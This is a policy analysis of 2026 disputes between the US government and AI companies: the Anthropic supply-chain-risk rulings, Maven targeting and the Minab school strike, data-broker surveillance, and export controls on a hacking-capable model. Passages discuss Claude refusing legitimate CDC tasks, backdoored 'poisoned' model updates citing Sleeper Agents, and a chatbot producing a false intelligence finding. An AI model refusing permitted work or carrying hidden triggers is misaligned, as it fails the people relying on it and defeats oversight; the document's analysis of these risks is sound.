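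Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Most of the argument concerned the words "otherwise manipulate". The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, for good or bad reasons. It reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks. It also reasoned that Anthropic denies users a function, since "deny" can mean decline to allow. The majority saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought them irrelevant under this law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

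The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concern, citing Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the dispute over the overseas operation. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

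These examples are weaker than they may appear. The refusals came from the commercial Claude, not Claude Gov. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that Anthropic had asserted that an operation would break its terms of use. But Michael wrote in his own memorandum that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use "clearly permitted" by the contract. Questioning a use could still worry the Pentagon, but it is not the same as claiming a right to stop an operation.

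The majority also decided that Hegseth did not have to examine each of the Pentagon's uses of Claude separately, because he could reasonably choose a "clean break" over the delay and expense of doing so. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the judges doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic much, since its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion.

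Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law puts "manipulate" at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and she thought the word should cover only similar acts done through deception. Otherwise, she warned, a contractor could be told to "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an online case summary, says Henderson thought Anthropic met the definition, but her published words show she thought it did not.

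The dissent's reading fits the purpose of the law better. On the majority's reading, the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" add little, because almost any act of sabotage also manipulates a product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority's best textual point is that this law uses "any person" where the older one uses "an adversary". But Congress may have chosen the wider phrase so that the Pentagon would not have to prove whom a supplier was working for, which would not make every openly stated restriction a security risk.

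### Where the two rulings conflict

The different definitions explain why the two courts could disagree about the label. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic had shown no bad motive. But the definitions do not explain the courts' disagreement over free speech and fair procedure, since Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day after the same dispute.

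On free speech, the majority decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its public advocacy. It noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic published its views. Lin had used the same fact against the government, reasoning that officials who feared sabotage by Anthropic would not have been trying to sign a new contract with it.

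Each court's explanation is probably partly right. Anthropic would almost certainly have kept its contract if it had accepted the clause, so its refusal mattered. But the refusal does not explain why Trump banned Claude from civilian agencies or why Hegseth told contractors to boycott the company. Lin was reviewing those orders, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion that is easier to defend as a purchasing decision.

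The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. Lin thought so, because the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude was installed and Anthropic could have corrected the mistake. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the matter was urgent and thought an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. The claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's decision to keep using Claude for up to six more months, although no department could have removed it immediately.

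The ban is partial. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling stops most of the agencies in her case from carrying out Trump's wider order. Contractors still do not know exactly what the ban covers, such as whether it applies to Claude in a company's accounting software or inside another firm's product. Justice Department lawyers had said the first designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The second law has its own rules, and Steptoe found that by 19 October the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the second ban broadly.

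On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision had been reported by early December.

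### Moving off Claude

The removal order gives rare evidence of how long a large military takes to replace an AI supplier. The Pentagon missed its 180-day deadline at the start of September, but the move was about 90 per cent complete by 10 September.

Some users were reluctant to give up Claude, and opinions differed on whether the replacements were as good. The last tenth of the work may also have been the hardest. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft memos can change models in a day, but Claude also ran the language features of the Maven Smart System, where engineers had to connect another model to classified data and test it on military tasks. The 90 per cent figure does not show how much this cost or whether staff worked more slowly afterwards.

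The Pentagon was also leaving under favourable conditions. Anthropic could not shut down the copies of Claude that the Pentagon and its contractors had installed, and it had offered to help with a transition, so staff could keep using the old model while engineers prepared a new one. If Anthropic had run Claude on its own servers and stopped the service in February, some units might have gone months without a good substitute. The six months are therefore better evidence about a planned departure than a sudden one.

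In May the Pentagon reached agreements with seven companies to put their technology on classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. Oracle later became the eighth. These agreements should make hold-up by any one company harder, but not all eight companies can replace Claude, because Oracle mainly supplies cloud computing and Nvidia is best known for its chips. If the Pentagon wants to replace one frontier model with another, the companies that make the strongest closed models matter most.

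Officials also cut the time to approve a company for classified networks from 18 months or more to less than three months. This was probably the most useful change, because a supplier already on the network can assume that no rival will replace it soon when approval takes 18 months. With faster approval, the Pentagon can credibly threaten to switch suppliers, even if it never does.

But the Pentagon had justified banning Anthropic partly by saying that AI models are too opaque to check thoroughly. If they are, shorter vetting could let in the hidden flaws the Pentagon says it fears. Some of the time saved may have been paperwork or waiting, so the number of months alone does not show whether the security checks became weaker.

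### Limits in the other companies' contracts

OpenAI announced its classified agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The agreement permits "all lawful purposes", as Hegseth's January order requires, but OpenAI says it also sets firm limits on the two uses Anthropic refused to allow. The contract bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also obtained the ban on deliberately tracking Americans through purchased personal data.

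OpenAI's limit on weapons is narrower than Anthropic's. Anthropic would have prohibited lethal autonomous warfare even if it was legal, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. The Pentagon writes many of those rules and can change them without a vote in Congress. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen the limit. That would be a real protection, but enforcing it would require knowing how the Pentagon was using the model on a classified network.

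Google's classified contract seems to have softer wording. According to press reports in April, it describes Google's AI as not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. The word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon a good deal of discretion, and stating what a product is intended for is weaker than promising not to use it in other ways.

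In an internal message that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". His opinion is weak evidence because he was writing about a competitor that had just replaced Anthropic. A better reason for caution is that the limits in these contracts mostly repeat or point to existing law, so they usually leave the same gaps.

OpenAI's main protection is technical. Its models stay in the cloud behind safeguards it controls, which gives it more power over a model in use than Anthropic ever had over Claude on the Pentagon's networks. If the Pentagon mainly fears that a supplier could interfere during a war, OpenAI's arrangement is riskier in that respect. The Pentagon seems either to trust OpenAI not to use this power or to expect no dispute because OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes".

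The D.C. Circuit's definition could also apply to OpenAI. A company that updates safeguards and blocks some requests controls how its product works, whatever its contract says about lawful purposes. The Pentagon has shown no wish to designate OpenAI, but it would have more leverage in a future disagreement now that a court has accepted this reading.

### Could a supplier interfere in wartime?

The Pentagon changed its account of the danger. On 17 March Michael told the California court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not reach the installed copies, and the government produced no evidence that Anthropic could. In a second statement a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were saying that the real threat was a "poisoned" new version of Claude.

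That second danger is technically possible. The *Sleeper Agents* experiment showed that a hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training, and ordinary tests might miss a rare trigger. But the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and could have kept the one it had already tested. Its audit of the existing Claude software had produced no public evidence of tampering. Every other supplier of a closed model could also hide a behaviour in it.

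Government lawyers answered that Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted it. Trust is a reasonable factor in choosing a supplier, especially when tests cannot prove that a product is safe. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly for two years, and a company planning secret sabotage would have had good reason to sign the clause and avoid attention. The government itself said that Anthropic might alter a model whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the clause would not have removed that risk.

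Open refusal is a more realistic problem than sabotage. Claude might decline a legitimate task because it resembles a forbidden one, and a soldier may not have time to rephrase the request. Models have already refused legitimate tasks at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic could also train a later version to refuse more requests. The Pentagon was entitled to avoid that risk, but it could have done so by testing Claude on the tasks that mattered, keeping a second model ready, or ending the contract.

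The government's best argument for going further is that ending its own contract would not remove Claude from products that other contractors supply. Lin replied that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors. The rule she cited is only a partial answer, because it applies to companies that the government has suspended, barred or proposed to bar, and it exempts off-the-shelf products. The Pentagon may therefore have needed some special order to keep Claude out of its contractors' systems. But it did not need to label Anthropic an adversary or tell contractors to end unrelated business with it.

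### Does punishment deter other companies?

Anthropic and its supporters argue that the designation will make companies less willing to work with the Pentagon or speak openly about their products. Some of the damage was immediate. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin's court that contractors had ended contracts and had to rebuild products that contained Claude.

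The D.C. Circuit's ruling may extend these worries beyond AI. National Law Review points out that an online software company can usually cut off a customer who does not pay, and that many companies can change a product through updates. If the government reads "deny" or "manipulate" broadly, it could call either ability a supply chain risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that contractors can no longer tell when enforcing an ordinary licence might expose them to a ban. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson raised much the same concern.

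Large companies have so far shown little sign of avoiding the Pentagon, and eight signed agreements within months of Anthropic's designation. They may have judged that the business was worth the risk, or that they could avoid trouble by accepting the clause. Smaller companies may be more cautious, since few could afford a long lawsuit or survive losing their government customers. Anthropic's rising valuation is a poor guide to what would happen to smaller companies, and Lin noted that much of its growth came after she suspended the ban.

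A group of 38 employees of leading AI companies told Lin's court that the measures discouraged professional debate about the risks of AI. OpenAI and Google staff also backed Anthropic in Washington, acting in their personal capacities. All of these employees were willing to speak, so they are not examples of silence, and people who decided to keep quiet are much harder to count.

The Pentagon has its own reason to want suppliers to be candid about their models' weaknesses. Amodei had told it that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, a judgement based on Anthropic's training and testing. Even if officials thought he was wrong, they needed to hear this before using a model in weapons. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that finds a similar weakness can report it privately and hope officials agree, but insisting on a written limit or explaining its position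 in public is riskier.

The Pentagon can reasonably answer that a supplier may give advice without having the final say. Michael welcomed the ruling because, he wrote, no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". A contract could require suppliers to report known weaknesses, protect them from retaliation when they do, and leave the decision to officials. But a company that thinks the remaining risk is too great must still be able to decline the work. By designating Anthropic rather than just replacing it, the Pentagon made declining much more damaging to the company.

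## From February 2026: company models in the Iran war and in domestic surveillance

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had six months to comply, so its staff were still using Claude inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, when the war began. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that the total had reached 13,000 by 6 April.

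### How a target moves through Maven

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. A truck or missile launcher usually enters the system as video from a drone or satellite. A computer-vision model, which recognises objects in images, draws a yellow box around the vehicle, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. A fixed site such as a naval base may enter as a record in an intelligence database, and that record may be years old.

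The work then passes back and forth between companies and the military.

| Step | What happens | Who supplies or does it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sensors and databases provide video, signals and records of known sites | Military and intelligence agencies |
| Detection | Computer-vision models label possible targets | The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, with help from companies |
| Combination | Maven puts the information on one map | Palantir |
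| Analysis | A language model answers questions, finds patterns and suggests courses of action | Anthropic's Claude, connected through Palantir's software |
| Matching | An algorithm ranks the aircraft or missiles that could carry out a strike | Palantir's software, which military staff operate |
| Decision | Analysts, lawyers and commanders review the target, and a crew fires | The military |

Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times.

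### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

The Pentagon had not released its inquiry by 26 November, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. The main public official findings therefore come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported in September. It concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The report is not binding,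 as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes, but prosecutors could eventually use it in an international court.

The Pentagon's findings are known only through officials who spoke to journalists, mostly anonymously. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary inquiry held the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

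The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show walls separating it from the base by 2017, and painted walls and play markings in 2018. According to Bloomberg, an American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The main database still listed the school as a military facility when staff loaded the record into Maven, and the school became a recommended target for the first day.

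Officials gave differing accounts of the warnings. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts, and that senior officers ignored, for "expediency", repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if they concern different systems or different people. But if officers dismissed the alerts, too much trust in software is only a small part of the explanation.

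Staff cuts had also removed a check. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and one might not have caught the error.

The claim about outdated intelligence is the best supported, because commercially available satellite images show the changes to the site. The claim about over-reliance on AI is weaker because it depends on unnamed officials. They could not explain why staff had expected Maven to find such errors, and blaming software may suit them because their colleagues approved the strike.

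The full inquiry would help settle this. Its findings reached Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official said the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. In May, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, promised Congress transparency. In July, members of Congress were demanding the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

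### Who is responsible for the error?

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software caused the error. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but added that people who use software like Maven often develop expectations that differ from the contract. An officer who sees a clean map drawn from more than 150 data sources may assume that those sources have been checked against one another.

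Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, because the company cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said it had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human had made the final decision.

If Amodei is right, the limit on autonomous weapons that Anthropic had fought to keep would not have protected the school. Requiring a human to decide does little good if the human relies on the same wrong record as the machine. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of military AI, warns that human approval could become little more than a "rubber stamp" as targeting speeds up. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that figure does not show how long anyone spent on Minab, because many teams worked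 at once and planners had prepared targets beforehand.

The Pentagon can see its own records, but it mostly rents the technology. According to Toh and Mullins, this limits its capacity to oversee the models, algorithms and flows of data behind its decisions. If a language model misreads a document, the Pentagon may have the model's answer on file but be unable to explain the error, and the company that might explain it never sees the file. Classification keeps both the records and any explanation from independent researchers and most of Congress.

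The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and a commander cannot pass that duty to a software supplier. Just Security notes that the Revolutionary Guard's buildings on the same block were lawful targets, so the dispute concerns the school building itself. An honest mistake is not automatically a crime, because the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take the required precautions. Better information was available, since the school operated openly and the changes were visible from space.

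American law gives suppliers considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. It is unclear how courts would apply this test to a language model, whose behaviour no specification fully describes. The third condition is sensible because it gives companies a legal reason to tell the Pentagon about their models' weaknesses. Foreign victims would also struggle to sue the US government, which has kept its immunity for combat and for harm suffered abroad.

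### Can AI reduce errors?

Militaries made targeting mistakes long before they had AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". An AI system could save lives by challenging those assumptions, but if it only copied existing procedures, it would make the same errors faster.

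Software could plausibly have caught the Minab error, because computer vision is good at repetitive work like comparing an old database record with newer satellite images. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that looks for evidence against a proposed target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it raises the question of why Maven lacked the feature before. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm, so companies do not supply them.

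The best evidence of a benefit from AI in this war concerns the safety of American aircrews. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time to get threat warnings to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. There is no comparable public evidence on whether AI reduced or increased mistaken strikes. The Pentagon would have to assess strikes afterwards and publish error rates with and without the software to provide it.

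Faster analysis could also give officers more time to think. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, worries that they will use the time to make more decisions instead of better ones.

Another incident in the war shows why AI analysis needs checking. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military.

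Officials looked more closely at the report and called off the operation when armed personnel were already preparing to board the ship, according to Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, which relays a CNN story. CNN could not identify the chatbot or establish what the ship was carrying. The report's standard format probably made it more convincing, since readers could not easily tell it from an experienced analyst's.

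### What "lawful use" permits at home

Anthropic's other limit concerned mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon replied that it wanted Claude only for lawful purposes, but the law allows a great deal of surveillance. A brief attached to ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) describes the gaps in the law as of March 2026. The two civil liberties groups are advocates and supported Anthropic in court, but much of their evidence comes from the government's own documents.

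Federal law restricts agencies more clearly when they demand data than when they buy it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a person's past phone locations from a phone company. No federal statute clearly stops an agency from buying similar records from a data broker. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what the government can demand from communications and computing providers, but it does not cover brokers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act regulates several kinds of surveillance but does not explicitly mention purchases.

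Agencies have used this freedom. In a January 2021 memo, the DIA acknowledged that it had been buying smartphone location data for two and a half years. It kept the American data in a separate database, which staff could search with internal approval. The military has also bought location data collected through a Muslim prayer app and dating apps, and several Pentagon agencies have bought records that can reveal which websites Americans visit.

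AI makes such data much more revealing. Suppose an agency buys location data for 10,000 phones, without names. A phone that spends most nights at one house and most weekdays at one office can often be matched to a person through public records. If an analyst needed an hour per phone, matching them all would take about five years of full-time work. An AI system might finish in a day, then add each person's browsing history and social media posts. The agency would need no new legal power at any step, because it already held the data.

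Intelligence agencies defend these purchases by reading *Carpenter* narrowly. The DIA has argued that the ruling did not address buying data or collecting it for national security. Intelligence agency lawyers have also suggested that the seller can consent to the sale. Another argument is practical: foreign spies can buy the same records, so a ban would bind only the American government. But a foreign spy service cannot arrest or deport people in the United States, so the same data gives the American government more power over them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence itself warned in 2022 that people could misuse commercial data to pry into private lives.

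Surveillance is also hard to challenge in court, because government lawyers often interpret the law in secret and people can hardly prove surveillance they don't know about. Government lawyers once read a statute on records "relevant" to an investigation as covering nearly all Americans' telephone records, and the public learned of this only from Edward Snowden. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages.

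A company's own limits may also have gaps. OpenAI's Pentagon contract prohibits deliberately tracking Americans through purchased data, but the ACLU and CDT point out that agencies buy worldwide datasets and treat the American records in them as collected unintentionally. The protection therefore depends on whether "deliberately" applies to later searches as well as the purchase. Anthropic's limit was also incomplete, since the company reportedly did not object to using Claude on material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' messages with people abroad.

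### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft has shown what a company can do when a government uses its servers for surveillance. In August 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

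Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The company disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It left its other Israeli contracts in place, including its cybersecurity work.

Microsoft could do this because it ran the servers, whereas Anthropic did not run those that held the Pentagon's copies of Claude. But running the servers had not revealed the problem to Microsoft. An earlier review, in May 2025, had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Microsoft said it did not read customers' content, and its second review relied on its own business records. Customers have good reason to want that privacy, but it meant Microsoft depended on journalists and their sources to learn of the problem.

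The cut-off may not have ended the surveillance, because a company's refusal cannot stop a government that has another willing supplier. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

### Contracts and the Senate bill

In October 2026 two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, proposed using the Pentagon's purchasing power to learn more about its AI suppliers. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the rules, which would require suppliers to:

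- disclose their security practices and who has access to model weights;
- report past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted action;
- report national security incidents, such as theft of weights, within 72 hours;
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material;
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete.

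These duties would give the Pentagon better reason to trust a model than a supplier's willingness to sign an "any lawful use" clause. They would also legally require some of the candour that Anthropic's supporters want. But a company that cannot see how its model is used could report only problems it found in its own tests or heard about from the Pentagon.

The duties Vincent describes would also require companies to give information to the Pentagon, but the Minab case shows how little the Pentagon tells the public. The duties would not require the Pentagon to publish an inquiry or have someone check targets for civilians, and they would not restrict searches of purchased data. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

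For now, contracts set many of the limits that Congress has not set. But the two parties can change a contract without anyone else's consent, and usually only they can enforce it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argues that one private company should not set the military's rules. On the other side of the dispute, the ACLU and CDT argue that a promise to obey inadequate law protects nobody. Legislation could meet both objections, because elected politicians would write the limits and every supplier would work under them.

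In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop police and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

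## April to December 2026: models that can break into computers, and the state's response

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could do work once associated mainly with intelligence agencies. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, it could find flaws in a very wide range of software and write working attacks on them without human help. Some of these flaws were zero-days, which the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. Anyone who finds a zero-day can report it so that it gets fixed or keep it for an attack. Spy agencies have long made that choice in secret, and Anthropic now had to make it for the zero-days its model found, which might be very numerous.

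The company withheld Mythos Preview from sale. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave early access to a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies, and to the US government, so they could repair their software first. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the model reportedly found flaws that human researchers had missed for decades in widely used systems.

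A short list of partners can protect many people, because a fix by a large cloud company reaches all its customers. A hospital with old or unusual equipment gains much less. Anthropic chose the partners, and no American law required it to hold the model back, so a less cautious company with the same model could have sold it to anyone.

A scheme like Glasswing can only give defenders extra time. AISI found that open-weight models tend to reach similar hacking abilities within months, and nobody can choose who downloads them. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

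### The June order and memorandum

The White House wanted a regular part in such decisions. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited leading AI executives to the signing of an executive order in late May, then abruptly postponed it. President Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for early access to AI models. The NSA's director would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could choose those partners with officials. The government would therefore see the model before even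 a Glasswing-style group did.

Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. That could help some of the organisations missing from Glasswing's list.

The order bars using this scheme to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Keeping the test classified makes sense, since developers could train a model to do well or badly on published questions. But a company may then spend heavily on a model before learning that it has crossed the threshold. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that Frazier and Rozenshtein called their analysis of the policy "AI Governance by Phone Call".

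Three days later, Trump addressed the government's own dependence on AI companies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company could disable or degrade an AI system they relied on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. He also told them to quickly bring in models from several vendors, and to offer willing labs threat intelligence, help vetting staff, and joint security exercises.

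The copies of Claude that the Pentagon had installed already met most of the first demand, because Anthropic could neither alter them nor switch them off. OpenAI, which updates its safeguards in the cloud, would presumably now need approval for any large change. The memorandum could reduce hold-up by suppliers, but it gives officials considerable leverage over them. Officials must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, and can grant waivers of up to a year. Suppliers may struggle to predict what conduct officials will count as inconsistent.

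The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's language on civil liberties "lip service". The ban adds little protection where the law has gaps, such as those for data that agencies buy.

### Ninety minutes' notice

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which was essentially its Mythos 5 model with safeguards for public use. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, and that Lutnick gave no specific details of the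 danger. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not tell which customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Secretary's order therefore cut off hospitals, banks and software firms that had nothing to do with the dispute, a week after Trump had told agencies to make sure that no company could cut the military off from its AI.

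Officials could hardly have acted faster, since a new regulation with public comment would have taken months and a statute probably longer. If foreign spies had been about to use Fable 5 against American networks, those months would have mattered. But the order also took the models away from people who were using them to find and repair flaws. It came after Anthropic had given the government a preview before release. Anthropic had therefore done much of what the voluntary scheme would involve, ten days after Trump announced the scheme and before the agencies were due to have it ready.

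### How using a model became an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular product. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

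Neither ground explains why typing a question into a model counts as an export. The weights stay on American servers, and the user receives only answers. The government seems to have relied on an older idea, the "deemed export". Under American law, a company that shows controlled technical information to a foreigner in California has exported it to that person's home country. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that this idea makes access to a model comparable to receiving controlled know-how.

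Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted that existing law extended this far. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and still on its website, the Commerce Department had concluded that using software over a network is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or code. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The regulation on military intelligence also applies only to particular countries, while Lutnick's order covered every foreigner.

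The practical argument for the order is stronger than the legal one. A spy who can get a model to write an attack doesn't need to steal its weights. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* adds that a model's answers can sometimes contain controlled technical information, so some control over access may be necessary. In the 1990s, Netscape could obey the export rules on encryption by making a weaker browser for foreigners. But Anthropic had no weaker version ready and no record of its users' nationalities, though it later changed its privacy policy to let it collect them.

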